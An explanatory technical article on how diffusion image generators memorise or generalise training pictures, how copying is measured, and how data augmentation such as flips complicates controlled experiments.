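# Memorisation and generalisation in image generators: what controlled experiments show and how data augmentation changes the result

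## What does it mean for an image generator to memorise or to generalise?

An image generator is a program that learns from a collection of pictures, called the training set, and then produces pictures. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It then makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. A model memorises when it stores particular training pictures, which becomes visible when it generates copies of them. Roughly, a model generalises when it produces new pictures that look as if they came from the same source as the training set.

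A network can generalise or memorise from the same photographs, depending on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,024 small greyscale photographs from CelebA, a public collection of faces, and had it generate 10,000 pictures at each of 40 points during training. They counted a picture as a copy if it was more than three times closer to one training photograph than to any other. After 190,000 updates, the network produced new faces, and none of the 10,000 pictures was a copy. After 1.62 million updates, 47.2% were copies.

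The difference matters for the privacy of the people in the photographs, since anyone who can run the second generator may obtain their pictures from it. It also matters for the copyright of photographers and artists. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) name both risks in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* and cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted a few training images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that makes images from text descriptions. The difference matters scientifically too, because a convincing face is poor evidence that a model has learned what faces look like if the model could have stored that face whole.

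### How a diffusion model trains and generates

Training repeats one small exercise a very large number of times:

1. Take a picture from the training set.
2. Choose a noise strength, σ (sigma), and add to every pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Give the noisy picture to the network, which outputs an estimate of the clean one.
4. Take the squared difference between the estimate and the clean picture, summed over all pixels, and adjust the network's weights slightly so that this error shrinks.

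Recovering the picture is easy when σ is small, because the picture is still plainly visible, but when σ is very large almost nothing of it remains and the network's estimate can only be a guess. In many designs the network estimates the noise instead of the picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that diffusion models could generate high-quality pictures, uses this approach. The two versions are equivalent, since subtracting the noise from the noisy picture leaves the clean one.

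Generation runs the other way, starting from a picture of pure noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses a starting σ of 80 for pictures whose own pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so any trace of a picture would be lost in the noise. The network's first estimate of the clean picture is a blur. The program moves part of the way towards this estimate, lowering σ, and then runs the network again on the slightly less noisy picture. In the simplest version, halving the noise means moving halfway to the current estimate. Later estimates are sharper because the network receives a less noisy picture, and the last step goes all the way to the final estimate. Karras and colleagues needed 35 evaluations of the network to make a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Some programs also add a little fresh noise along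 the way.

### The ideal denoiser

Suppose training succeeded completely and the network reached the lowest error that any function could reach on its training set. Karras and colleagues derive what that function is. It is the ideal denoiser, and it has a simple form:

output = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the training pictures and dᵢ is the distance between the noisy input and picture i, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The output is an average of the training pictures, with more weight on those closer to the input. It is an average because any of the training pictures could have produced the input, given the right noise, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. For bell-curve noise, the weights wᵢ are those probabilities,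 apart from a common factor that cancels.

Two "pictures" of a single pixel are enough to see what follows. Let the training set be the numbers 0 and 1, and let the noisy input be 0.3. Its distance from 0 is 0.3 and its distance from 1 is 0.7, which gives these results:

| σ | weight of 0 | weight of 1 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.9976 | 0.4995 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.783 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.487 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
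| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.00000000002 | 0.000000002 |

At high noise, the input gives almost no information about which training value it came from, so the output is close to 0.5, the mean of the training set. At σ = 1, the output is about 0.45. At σ = 0.1, noise would almost never move a 1 as far as 0.3, so the output is practically 0.

If generation with this function starts at 0.3 with σ = 1, the output is 0.45, and halving σ moves the value halfway to the output, to 0.375. At σ = 0.5 the output is 0.378, so the value barely changes. At σ = 0.25 the output drops to about 0.12, and lowering σ to 0.1 brings the value down to 0.22. At σ = 0.1 the output is 0 to eleven decimal places, and the last step brings the value to 0. A starting value above 0.5 would have ended at 1. Only a start at exactly 0.5 stays between the two, and random noise has practically no chance of producing that value.

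The same thing happens with real pictures, but more abruptly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the squared distance is a sum over all of them. If one training picture's squared distance from the input is larger than another's by an average of 0.01 per number, the total difference is about 31, and at σ = 1 the further picture gets roughly a five-millionth of the nearer one's weight. One picture therefore accounts for almost all of the average while there is still a lot of noise left. Gu and colleagues generated pictures directly from the formula, without a neural network, and got replicas of training pictures.

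A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only copy its training pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues note one theoretical exception, a training set that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but no real collection comes close to that size. In practice, a diffusion model produces new pictures only because its network falls short of the optimum of its training objective. An untrained network also falls short, but it produces rubbish. Whether a model generalises depends on how its network falls short, and in particular on whether the network blends training pictures into plausible new ones where the ideal denoiser would pick one of them.

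### Why classifiers are different

This is odd to anyone who knows neural networks from classification, the task of naming what a picture shows, where a perfect fit to the training set can be harmless. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with the usual measures against overfitting switched off. It correctly named every training picture and 85.75% of unseen ones. The network had enough capacity to memorise the training set, since it also reached 100% on the training pictures when the true labels were replaced with random ones. With random labels, it scored 9.78% on unseen pictures, about what guessing would give.

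The formula for the ideal denoiser shows how a diffusion model differs from a classifier. A classifier's training error depends only on its answers for the training pictures, so a classifier that fits them perfectly may still give sensible answers for other pictures. Diffusion training adds Gaussian noise, which gives every possible noisy picture some probability. The training error therefore has a best answer for every input, which is an average of training pictures, and a diffusion model that fits perfectly must give that answer everywhere.

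Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that a classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise, whereas a diffusion model that fully memorises its training data cannot. They conclude that theories of why overfitted classifiers do well cannot simply be applied to diffusion models. The argument is sound for *full* memorisation, where it follows almost directly from the formula, but it does not rule out a model that partly memorises and partly generalises. The later of the two face generators, for example, copied in 47.2% of cases, and the same test did not count the rest of its output as copies.

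### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu also say that generalisation requires both novelty and fidelity at once. Novelty means that the outputs are not copies of training pictures. Fidelity means that they look as if they came from the same source as the training pictures, in both quality and variety. A generator of pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that replays its training set has high fidelity but no novelty.

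The distinction matters in practice because a good score on the usual quality measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is no evidence that a model produces new pictures. FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, and lower is better, so copies of real pictures score well. Gu and colleagues found that FID was close to its best when a model had memorised a large part of its training set. Marion and Wu saw hardly any difference between FID measured against training pictures and FID measured against unseen ones, even as their models shifted to copying.

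Other researchers look at how much the model depends on its training set. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, say that a model generalises when training it on a different sample of pictures from the same source would have produced nearly the same model. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) uses a similar idea, in which a memorising model is highly sensitive to the particular examples it was trained on and a generalising one much less so. This is a strict condition on novelty, but it does not guarantee fidelity, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a network that returned the same grey square whatever its training set would meet this condition.

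Some outputs are neither copies nor new pictures. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, adds a class of "spurious" pictures. The model produces these repeatedly, so they are stored patterns of a kind, but they match nothing in the training set. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) looks for memorisation in models that rarely copy outright, and reports that the gap between their denoising error on training and held-out pictures widens during training. It also cites work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which generated pictures moved closer to the training data while the error on unseen pictures was still falling.

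For this reason, *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) warns against treating overfitting and memorisation as the same thing. A model can denoise its training pictures better than unseen ones, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and still generate novel pictures. The ideal denoiser is the extreme case, and a real network may stop at many points short of it.

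### Augmentation, regularisation and controlled experiments

Two common training practices affect how much a network memorises rather than generalises. The first is data augmentation, which means training on altered versions of each picture. A common example is the horizontal flip, where the network sees a photograph mirrored left to right half of the time, so a car facing left also appears facing right. Another is the random crop, which shows the network a different part of the picture each time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes augmentation as a way to reduce overfitting, since the network no longer sees exactly the same picture repeatedly.

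Augmentation can change what a generator produces, a side effect that doesn't arise with a classifier, because the altered pictures become training pictures too. With flips on, the ideal denoiser averages over the originals and their mirror images, and can generate either. A mirrored car is acceptable, but a generator trained on rotated pictures would also produce rotated ones. Karras and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the alterations made to each picture as an input during training, and setting them all to zero when the network generates.

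The second habit is explicit regularisation, which deliberately limits how closely the network fits the training data. Weight decay, a common example, pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero throughout training, so weights stay large only if they keep improving the fit to the data. Dropout, another example, blanks out a random share of the network's internal signals at each update. Ho and colleagues used both habits on CIFAR-10. Flips improved the pictures slightly, and they set dropout to 10% because without it the samples showed signs of overfitting.

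Usage is not settled. Zhang and colleagues count augmentation as one form of explicit regularisation, whereas *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) argues that it should not be classed with weight decay and dropout. There is a practical case for keeping them apart, because they can differ a great deal in effect. In Zhang and colleagues' classifier, weight decay alone raised accuracy on unseen pictures from 85.75% to 86.03%, and random crops alone raised it to 89.31%. With both on it was 89.05%. (These CIFAR-10 runs used no dropout, and the comparison does not cover flips or weight averaging.)

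That comparison is a small controlled experiment, in which one factor changes and the rest stay fixed, so any difference in the result must come from that factor. The random-label experiment is another, since the pictures, the network and the training method stayed the same. Controlled experiments take more care with diffusion models. Marion and Wu used only one type of network because they consider it delicate to compare different types in a controlled way. Even the size of the training set is hard to change alone. If a larger set gets the same number of updates, the network sees each picture less often, so a drop in copying might come from fewer repetitions rather than from the size of the set. Repetition is then a confound, a factor that changes along with the one under study, so that its effect can be mistaken for the other's. Bonnaire and colleagues removed this confound by repeating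 some runs with the whole training set in every update, so that each picture appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later with more pictures.

Augmentation can also be a confound, since it changes which pictures the network sees and how many. In the face experiment, Bonnaire and colleagues used no augmentation, not even flips or random crops, so that they could control exactly what the model saw. They also did not use weight averaging, the common practice of generating images with an average of the network's weights, updated throughout training. They mention neither dropout nor weight decay in their description of the set-up. Marion and Wu did use weight averaging, but do not say in their paper whether they used flips, crops, dropout or weight decay.

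## How is copying measured, and what does the number depend on?

The 47.2% figure in the face experiment is a memorisation ratio, the share of generated pictures that count as copies under a stated test. A generated picture almost never matches a training picture in every pixel value, so researchers have to decide how similar the two must be to count as a copy, and the ratio depends on that decision. The number of copies also depends on how many pictures the researchers generate and whether they count a repeated copy once or every time.

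### Why a fixed pixel distance fails

The simplest test measures the pixel distance from a generated picture to the nearest training picture and counts a copy if that distance is below a fixed limit. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023, often cited as Carlini and colleagues) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They measured distance as the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02 on this scale. Even with a limit of 0.05, nearly every picture counted as a copy was a plain blue sky or a green landscape.

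Smooth pictures are all close to one another. A newly generated sky lies near many training skies because skies have little detail that could differ. In one example from Nasr and colleagues, the nearest training picture to a generated sky was at a distance of 0.06, and many others were about as near. In another, a real copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away. Any fixed distance limit that catches the copy would therefore also flag the sky. They also tried other measures of visual similarity, including one that uses the features of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, and found none that reliably picked out copies on CIFAR-10.

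### Comparing the nearest picture with its neighbours

The remedy is to ask whether the nearest training picture is unusually near, given how near the others are. Two versions are in use.

The distance-ratio test divides a generated picture's distance to the nearest training picture by its distance to the second nearest, and counts it as a copy if the ratio is below 1/3. The test comes from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yoon, Choi and colleagues. Gu and colleagues adopted it too, and Bonnaire and colleagues used it for their face images. The 1/3 threshold has no theoretical basis, but Gu and colleagues justify it by its agreement with what people perceive as a copy.

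The calibrated distance of Nasr and colleagues uses more neighbours:

calibrated distance = (distance to the nearest training picture) / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

A value below 1 means that the nearest picture is less than half as far away as the average of the 50. This makes 1 the natural cut-off, although the paper does not state one. It reports that the result was not sensitive to the factor of 0.5 or to the number of neighbours.

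The two tests can disagree. The distances in this table are invented, but they follow the examples above:

| Generated picture | Nearest | Second nearest | Average of 50 nearest | Distance ratio | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New blue sky | 0.06 | 0.061 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| Close copy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Looser copy | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.197 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
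| Close copy of a picture that is in the set twice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.194 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The sky fails both tests and the close copy passes both. The looser copy narrowly fails the ratio test but passes the other. The last row shows a more serious problem. If the training set contains a picture twice, a perfect copy of it is equally near to both, so the ratio test misses it. Nasr and colleagues used a duplicate-finding program to remove 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and found 23% fewer copies after retraining. Duplicates may therefore be among the pictures that a model is most likely to copy, and the ratio test is worst at detecting copies of them. The ratio test also gets somewhat harder to pass as the training set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a second picture close to the generated one.

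Researchers also vary the cut-off. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an output as a copy when the nearest picture is only 1.5 times closer than the second, a ratio of 2/3. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the test to squared distances and leaves the constant open, so a cut-off of 1/3 would be 1/9 there. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice can matter in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They trained a flow-matching model on 10,240 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture. With a cut-off of 1/3 they found practically no copies at any point in training, but with 0.8 and 0.9 the share of outputs counted as copies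 rose as training went on. They don't regard this as memorisation, though it does mean the outputs were moving towards single training pictures.

When the measure of copying changes, trends within one study seem to change less than the numbers do. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorisation has no unique working definition. It counts memorisation as starting when a third of the generated pictures are copies, and it finds the same trends with a sixth or a twelfth. Gu and colleagues repeated their comparisons using the average distance to the nearest training picture instead of the memorisation ratio, and their conclusions held. Memorisation ratios from two papers are therefore hard to compare, even where both papers are right about what raises and lowers the ratio.

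### Similarity of learned features

Pixel distance, however it is calibrated, can be large between a photograph and an obvious copy of it, such as one that has been mirrored or shifted by two pixels. Flips during training make this a practical problem. Some researchers therefore compare features instead of pixels. Marion and Wu use SSCD, an existing network trained specifically to detect copied images. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and around 0 when they have nothing in common. Marion and Wu count a generated picture as a copy if its similarity to any training picture exceeds 0.6.

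The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents this similarity test alongside the distance-ratio test, but the two are not interchangeable. The similarity test has a fixed limit, so a duplicate in the training set does not distort its result. But a fixed limit failed with the blue skies, and it works here only if the features separate two different skies better than pixels do. Marion and Wu do not report checking this on CIFAR-10, where each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. CLIP features failed on the same collection, which is a reason to check.

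### 1,280 copies or none

For the best-known count of copies on CIFAR-10, from 2023, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures. They generated 65,536 pictures with each model, 1,048,576 in total. Using the calibrated distance, they found copies of 1,280 distinct training pictures, about 2.5% of the collection. Gu and colleagues later trained a model on all 50,000 pictures and generated 10,000 pictures at each check. They found no copies, even after 12,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

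Sample size explains only part of the difference. If a model copies at a rate p, the chance of seeing no copies among 10,000 pictures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. Finding no copies in 10,000 pictures therefore rules out only rates above about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence. The 16 models had a rate of at least 1,280 in 1,048,576, or 0.12%. The true rate could be higher because Nasr and colleagues counted each training picture once, however often the models reproduced it. At 0.12%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 12 copies on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 200,000.

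It explains much more of the gap for models trained on the full collection. Nasr and colleagues applied the same test to two published models that had seen all 50,000 pictures. From about a million samples each, they recovered 232 training pictures from the model of Ho and colleagues and 301 from a later OpenAI model. That is at least 2.2 and 2.9 copies per 10,000 samples. At exactly those rates, a set of 10,000 samples would contain no copies about 11% and 6% of the time, respectively, so Gu and colleagues' zero is not very surprising. They found zero at every check, which is stronger evidence than a single zero, but repeated checks of one model are not independent samples.

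The fall from 1,280 to 232 or 301 may be partly due to how copies are counted. One model that generates a million pictures will repeat the same few copies, and repeats don't add to a count of distinct pictures. Sixteen models trained on different halves of the data have more distinct pictures to copy.

Gu and colleagues checked whether 10,000 samples were enough. They generated 50,000 pictures from each of two models, drew smaller samples from these and found that the proportion of copies hardly changed once a sample had more than 10,000 pictures. Those models copied 92% and 61% of the time, so the check shows only that 10,000 samples are enough to measure a high rate of copying. If a model copied once in every 10,000 pictures on average, a sample of that size would contain no copies 37% of the time. Sule and colleagues had this problem with a model trained on 4,096 ImageNet pictures, where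 one check found 3 copies in 10,000 samples but they saw no sustained copying.

Much else differed between the two experiments:

| | Nasr and colleagues' 16 models | Gu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 25,000 each | 50,000 |
| Network and training code | OpenAI's Improved Diffusion | the design of Karras and colleagues |
| Length of training | not stated | up to 12,000 epochs |
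| Augmentation | not stated for these models | none |
| Weight decay | not stated | none |
| Weight averaging | not stated | on |
| Dropout | not stated | not stated |
| Test | calibrated distance | distance ratio below 1/3 |
| What they counted | distinct training pictures | generated pictures |

Nasr and colleagues mention training on flipped pictures when describing their membership tests, for which they trained other models with their own code. This does not establish whether the 16 models were also trained with flips.

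Nobody changed these factors one at a time, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gap. Smaller training sets make copying more likely, which would raise the count of Nasr and colleagues, and the ratio test misses duplicates, which would lower that of Gu and colleagues. The difference in training length probably narrowed the gap. OpenAI's CIFAR-10 model processed 64 million pictures, equivalent to 2,560 epochs on half the collection, so if the 16 models followed that recipe, Gu and colleagues trained for far longer and still found no copies. They also left out augmentation, which should have given them more copies, so the flips probably do not explain the gap.

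### Why FID does not detect copying

Copies get a good FID because of how the score works. To compute it, one passes every picture through an image-recognition network, which returns a list of features. One then takes the average m of these lists over the generated pictures and over the real ones, together with a table C of how the features vary and vary together (the covariance matrix). The score is

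FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Nothing in the formula compares a single generated picture with a single training picture. If a generator just draws pictures at random from its training set, both averages agree and both tables agree, so the score against that set is zero, apart from sampling error.

Real models behave much as the formula suggests. Gu and colleagues' model trained on 1,000 pictures copied 92% of the time and had an FID of 7.99. With 2,000 pictures, copying fell to 61% and the FID worsened to 14.41. Both scores compare the model's output with its own training pictures, which favours a model that copies. Two models can also have the same FID but copy different amounts. Nasr and colleagues found an FID of 2.9 for both the OpenAI model and StyleGAN-ADA, an older type of generator that does not work by removing noise. Among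 about a million pictures generated by each, they found 301 training pictures from the OpenAI model and 150 from StyleGAN-ADA.

Marion and Wu explain why scoring against unseen pictures changes so little. The training pictures and the unseen ones come from the same source, so the two sets lie close together by this measure, and anything close to one must be close to the other.

### Measures that need no generated pictures

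Copy tests take a lot of computation. Sule and colleagues generated each picture in 100 steps and used 10,000 pictures per check, so each point on a curve required running the network a million times. Tracking the denoising error during training takes less computation. Marion and Wu date the start of memorisation to the moment when the error on unseen pictures separates from the error on training pictures. Both errors are needed, because in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet experiments the error on unseen pictures kept falling throughout, even for models that ended up copying more than 95% of the time. *Beyond Sample Copying* proposes a measure of the path that a picture takes during denoising, to be used alongside copy tests and the error on unseen pictures.

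Sule and colleagues propose the curvature of the loss as a measure of copying. The loss is the network's denoising error on a clean picture, averaged over noise levels and random noise. Its curvature is how quickly the slope of this error changes as the pixel values move slightly away from those of the picture.

The one-pixel training set of 0 and 1 shows why this should be related to memorisation. At σ = 0.1, the ideal denoiser returns practically 0 for any input near 0. If the clean value is x, close to 0, its squared error is therefore about x². The error is lowest exactly at the training value and rises on both sides, with a second derivative of 2. Compare a denoiser that has stored nothing and simply returns its input. Its expected squared error is σ², or 0.01, whatever x is, so its curvature is zero. (It is also a poor denoiser, and low curvature alone is no sign of quality.)

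For a real picture, the second derivatives form a table with one entry for every pair of pixel values. Sule and colleagues define curvature as the sum of the squares of all entries. A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 pixel values, so its table has about 151 million entries, too many to compute for every picture. In their more detailed ImageNet runs, they instead estimated the sum of the diagonal entries, using 32 random probes per picture.

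The researchers trained on ImageNet and on greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels, and do not say whether they used flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. The average curvature over training pictures rose along with copying, but it began to rise before any copies appeared, so the rise alone does not show when copying starts. On CelebA, the curvature over unseen pictures was a better sign. It matched the curvature over training pictures at first, then separated from it at about the point where copying accelerated. The researchers suggest stopping training when the relative gap grows too large. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked at around 100,000 updates, when most of the models were already copying, and they acknowledge that this is too late to serve as a warning. The curvature at a single picture also does not predict how often the model will copy it.

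Curvature also gives no percentage of copies. Sule and colleagues measured that percentage with the ordinary distance-ratio test on 10,000 generated pictures. At the end of training, it was about 23% for a standard diffusion model trained on 10,240 CelebA faces and about 0% for one trained on the same number of ImageNet pictures. With flow matching, the figures were 40% and 0.1%. Curvature was higher for the faces in both cases. The difference between the collections is not necessarily due to what the pictures show, because they also differed in size and colour. Each greyscale face consisted of 1,024 numbers, and each colour ImageNet picture consisted of 12,288.

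The same paper defines memorisation in a way that avoids the blue-sky problem. It compares two models, one trained with a given picture and one trained without it. The picture's *counterfactual memorisation* is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities of generating it. A plain sky should score low, since a model that never saw that picture would still produce something like it. Sule and colleagues prove a bound on this quantity that depends on the curvature and on the distance to the nearest other training picture, but the proof needs many assumptions, and they call the result a plausibility argument.

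Measuring copying directly would take one extra training run per picture. The researchers instead removed the ten most-copied pictures at once, from training sets of 128 and 1,024 pictures, and compared denoising errors rather than probabilities. For most of training, the curvature of the model without the ten pictures roughly followed the difference in error. This relation no longer held late in training, when copying was heavy and the curvature rose while the difference kept growing.

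## Why do researchers switch augmentation and regularisation off?

Gu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation "to avoid any ambiguity regarding memorization". They do not explain the ambiguity, but flips can cause it. A network trained with flips may generate a mirrored copy of a training photograph, which the distance-ratio test can miss.

### Is a mirrored training picture a copy?

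A generated mirror image of a training photograph should count as a copy if the concern is the privacy of the person in it, because the mirrored face is still that person's face. It should also count if the question is whether the network stored a whole picture, as long as the network trained with flips, because the mirrored picture was then one of the pictures it had to fit. Without flips the answer is less clear, since a network that generates a mirrored version absent from its training data has done more than store a picture.

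A researcher who counts mirrored training pictures as copies still needs a test that detects them. A test that compares distances to the nearest training pictures can miss them, as an example with two-pixel pictures shows. Mirroring swaps the left and right values. Suppose the training set is A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.6, 0.9) and C = (0.52, 0.48), and the generator produces (0.1, 0.9), the exact mirror image of A. Its distance is 1.13 from A, 0.59 from C and 0.50 from B. The nearest training picture is B, and the ratio of the nearest distance to the second nearest is 0.84. The test counts a picture as a copy only if this ratio is below 1/3, so it classifies the mirrored copy of A as new.

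The obvious remedy is to add the mirrored pictures to the list the test searches. The output's distance from the mirrored A is then 0, so the ratio is also 0.

Adding the mirrored pictures to the list causes a new error. C is nearly symmetrical, so its mirror image (0.48, 0.52) lies very close to it. Suppose the generator produces (0.505, 0.495), a slightly blurred copy of C. If the list contains only the originals, this picture is 0.021 from C and 0.416 from B, so the ratio is 0.05 and the test detects the copy. If the list also contains the mirrored pictures, the second nearest picture is C's own mirror image, at 0.035. The ratio rises to 0.6 and the test misses the copy. This is the duplicate problem again, because a nearly symmetrical picture and its mirror image are near-duplicates.

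The repair is to do the comparison in two steps:

1. For each training picture, measure the distance from the output to every version of it (here the original and the mirror image) and keep only the smallest.
2. Divide the smallest of these distances by the second smallest, so that the comparison is always between two different training pictures.

| Output | Ratio, originals only | Ratio, originals and mirror images in one list | Ratio, repaired test |
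|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9), A mirrored | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.505, 0.495), C blurred | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) took the first of these steps with generators that produce neural network weights instead of pictures. One of the generators had trained on copies of networks with their hidden-layer neurons reordered as augmentation. For that generator, they searched all possible reorderings of the training networks for the closest match to each output. This case is less ambiguous than the mirrored photograph, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network computes.

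Random crops make the search longer, because a window of 28 by 28 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 5 × 5 = 25 positions, or 50 versions with mirror images. These versions could also distort the calibrated distance, which compares the distance to the nearest picture with the average distance to the 50 nearest. One extra mirror image would hardly change that average, but the versions of a single picture could fill all 50 places. A similarity test with a fixed limit avoids this problem because it compares a generated picture with one training picture at a time, though every extra version gives the generated picture another chance of falling within the limit.

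The ambiguity can distort other results besides the count of copies. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) sorted generated pictures into memorised, spurious and generalised ones, where a spurious picture recurs in the output but matches no training picture. They trained without flips, which avoided a possible error. If they had used flips and searched only the original pictures for matches, a mirrored copy that recurred would have been counted as spurious. On CIFAR-10, the spurious group peaked at about 4% of the output, in a model trained on 5,862 pictures, so a modest number of mirrored copies could have produced a false peak.

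For flips alone, the repaired test takes little extra compute because it only doubles the number of distance calculations. So ambiguity about what counts as a copy is a fair reason to keep an experiment simple, but researchers don't have to give up augmentation because of it.

### How many pictures are in the training set?

Pham and colleagues left out flips for a different reason. They wanted their measurements to reflect the size of the training set, and flips increase the number of patterns the network sees.

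The ideal denoiser shows exactly what happens to that number. With flips on half of the time, its output becomes

output = (w₁y₁ + w₁′y₁′ + … + wₙyₙ + wₙ′yₙ′) / (w₁ + w₁′ + … + wₙ + wₙ′)

where yᵢ′ is the mirror image of training picture yᵢ, and its weight wᵢ′ comes from its own distance to the noisy input. This is the ideal denoiser of an unaugmented training set that contains N originals and N mirror images. The average runs over up to 2N different pictures (fewer if some are perfectly symmetrical), so a curve that shows copying against N has the wrong horizontal axis.

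The error matters most when someone compares two papers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pham and colleagues, copying began to fall at about 2,000 training pictures and levelled off at about 16,000. If a mirror image counts as a full extra picture, flips would move their peak in spurious pictures from 5,862 originals to about 2,931. That shift is nearly as large as the one they saw between a network with 8.9 million parameters, which peaked at 2,568 pictures, and one with 35.7 million, which peaked at 5,862. A reader who didn't know that only one of two studies had used flips could therefore mistake their effect for a fourfold difference in network size. If a single study used flips throughout, its counts of training pictures would all be wrong by the same factor, and most comparisons within it would still hold.

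Researchers have no simple way to correct the number of training pictures for random crops. Counting the 50 versions of each picture separately would turn 50,000 pictures into 2.5 million, but moving the crop window by one pixel leaves almost the same picture. The effective number must lie between 50,000 and 2.5 million, but researchers can't determine where from the set-up.

### Do flips act like doubled data?

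The formula suggests that training on N pictures with flips should lead to about as much copying as training on 2N different pictures without flips, given the same number of updates.

Without augmentation, Gu and colleagues' models copied 92% of the time after training on 1,000 pictures, 61% on 2,000 and 17% on 4,000. If flips act like doubled data, a model trained with flips on 1,000 pictures should copy about 61% of the time, and one trained with flips on 2,000 about 17%. These predictions assume that the models being compared receive the same number of updates. Gu and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs on every set size, so the model with 2,000 pictures received twice as many updates as the model with 1,000. A model trained with flips on 1,000 pictures would need 80,000 epochs to match it. After 40,000 epochs, it would have seen each version of a picture only half as often as the model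 with 2,000 pictures saw each of its pictures, and should copy less than 61% of the time.

The choice of copy test matters here too. About half of the copies would be mirrored, and a test that compared images only with the originals would miss most of those. Flips would then appear to cut copying from 92% to about 30%, when the real fall was to 61%.

The prediction also covers when copying starts. In Bonnaire and colleagues' face experiments, copying began after roughly 300 updates per training picture. For 1,024 faces that is about 307,000 updates, which flips should double to about 614,000.

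Doubling is better read as an upper limit, because the effect is likely to be somewhat smaller. A mirror image has the same colours and textures as its original, so a network may be able to store the pair using less capacity than it would need for two unrelated photographs. Flips should also improve fidelity less than new photographs would, because they only show existing scenes facing the other way. Membership tests, which estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given picture was in its training set, are one way to check this limit, and *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes the runs without flips that such a check needs.

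### Matching the theory

Most theory describes the training set without augmentation. When Gu and colleagues derive the ideal denoiser, they treat the data as N equally probable points, one for each training picture. Including flips would only require replacing the N points with 2N.

Other theories are harder to adapt. Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a simplified network mathematically and assume that the training examples are independent draws from the source. A mirror image is not an independent draw, because the original completely determines it. An experiment that adds flipped images would therefore test their theory under conditions it does not cover.

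To keep the comparison clean, they also used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a fixed learning rate. More elaborate methods adapt the size of their steps during training, which makes it harder to compare how long things take. They later repeated the analysis with Adam, a widely used adaptive method, on artificial data drawn from two bell curves. Both phases of training took far fewer updates, but copying still began later in proportion to the size of the training set, so the simpler method does not seem to have created the result. A similar check would be needed to rule out an effect from leaving out flips.

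### Reaching the point where copying starts

An experiment on copying also has to run until the model copies, which can take a long time. Marion and Wu found it hard to design one that gave both reasonable pictures and eventual memorisation on a limited budget. A model trained on very few pictures memorises them easily, but its output is poor. Training on a large collection with standard settings produces good pictures, but the model never starts copying.

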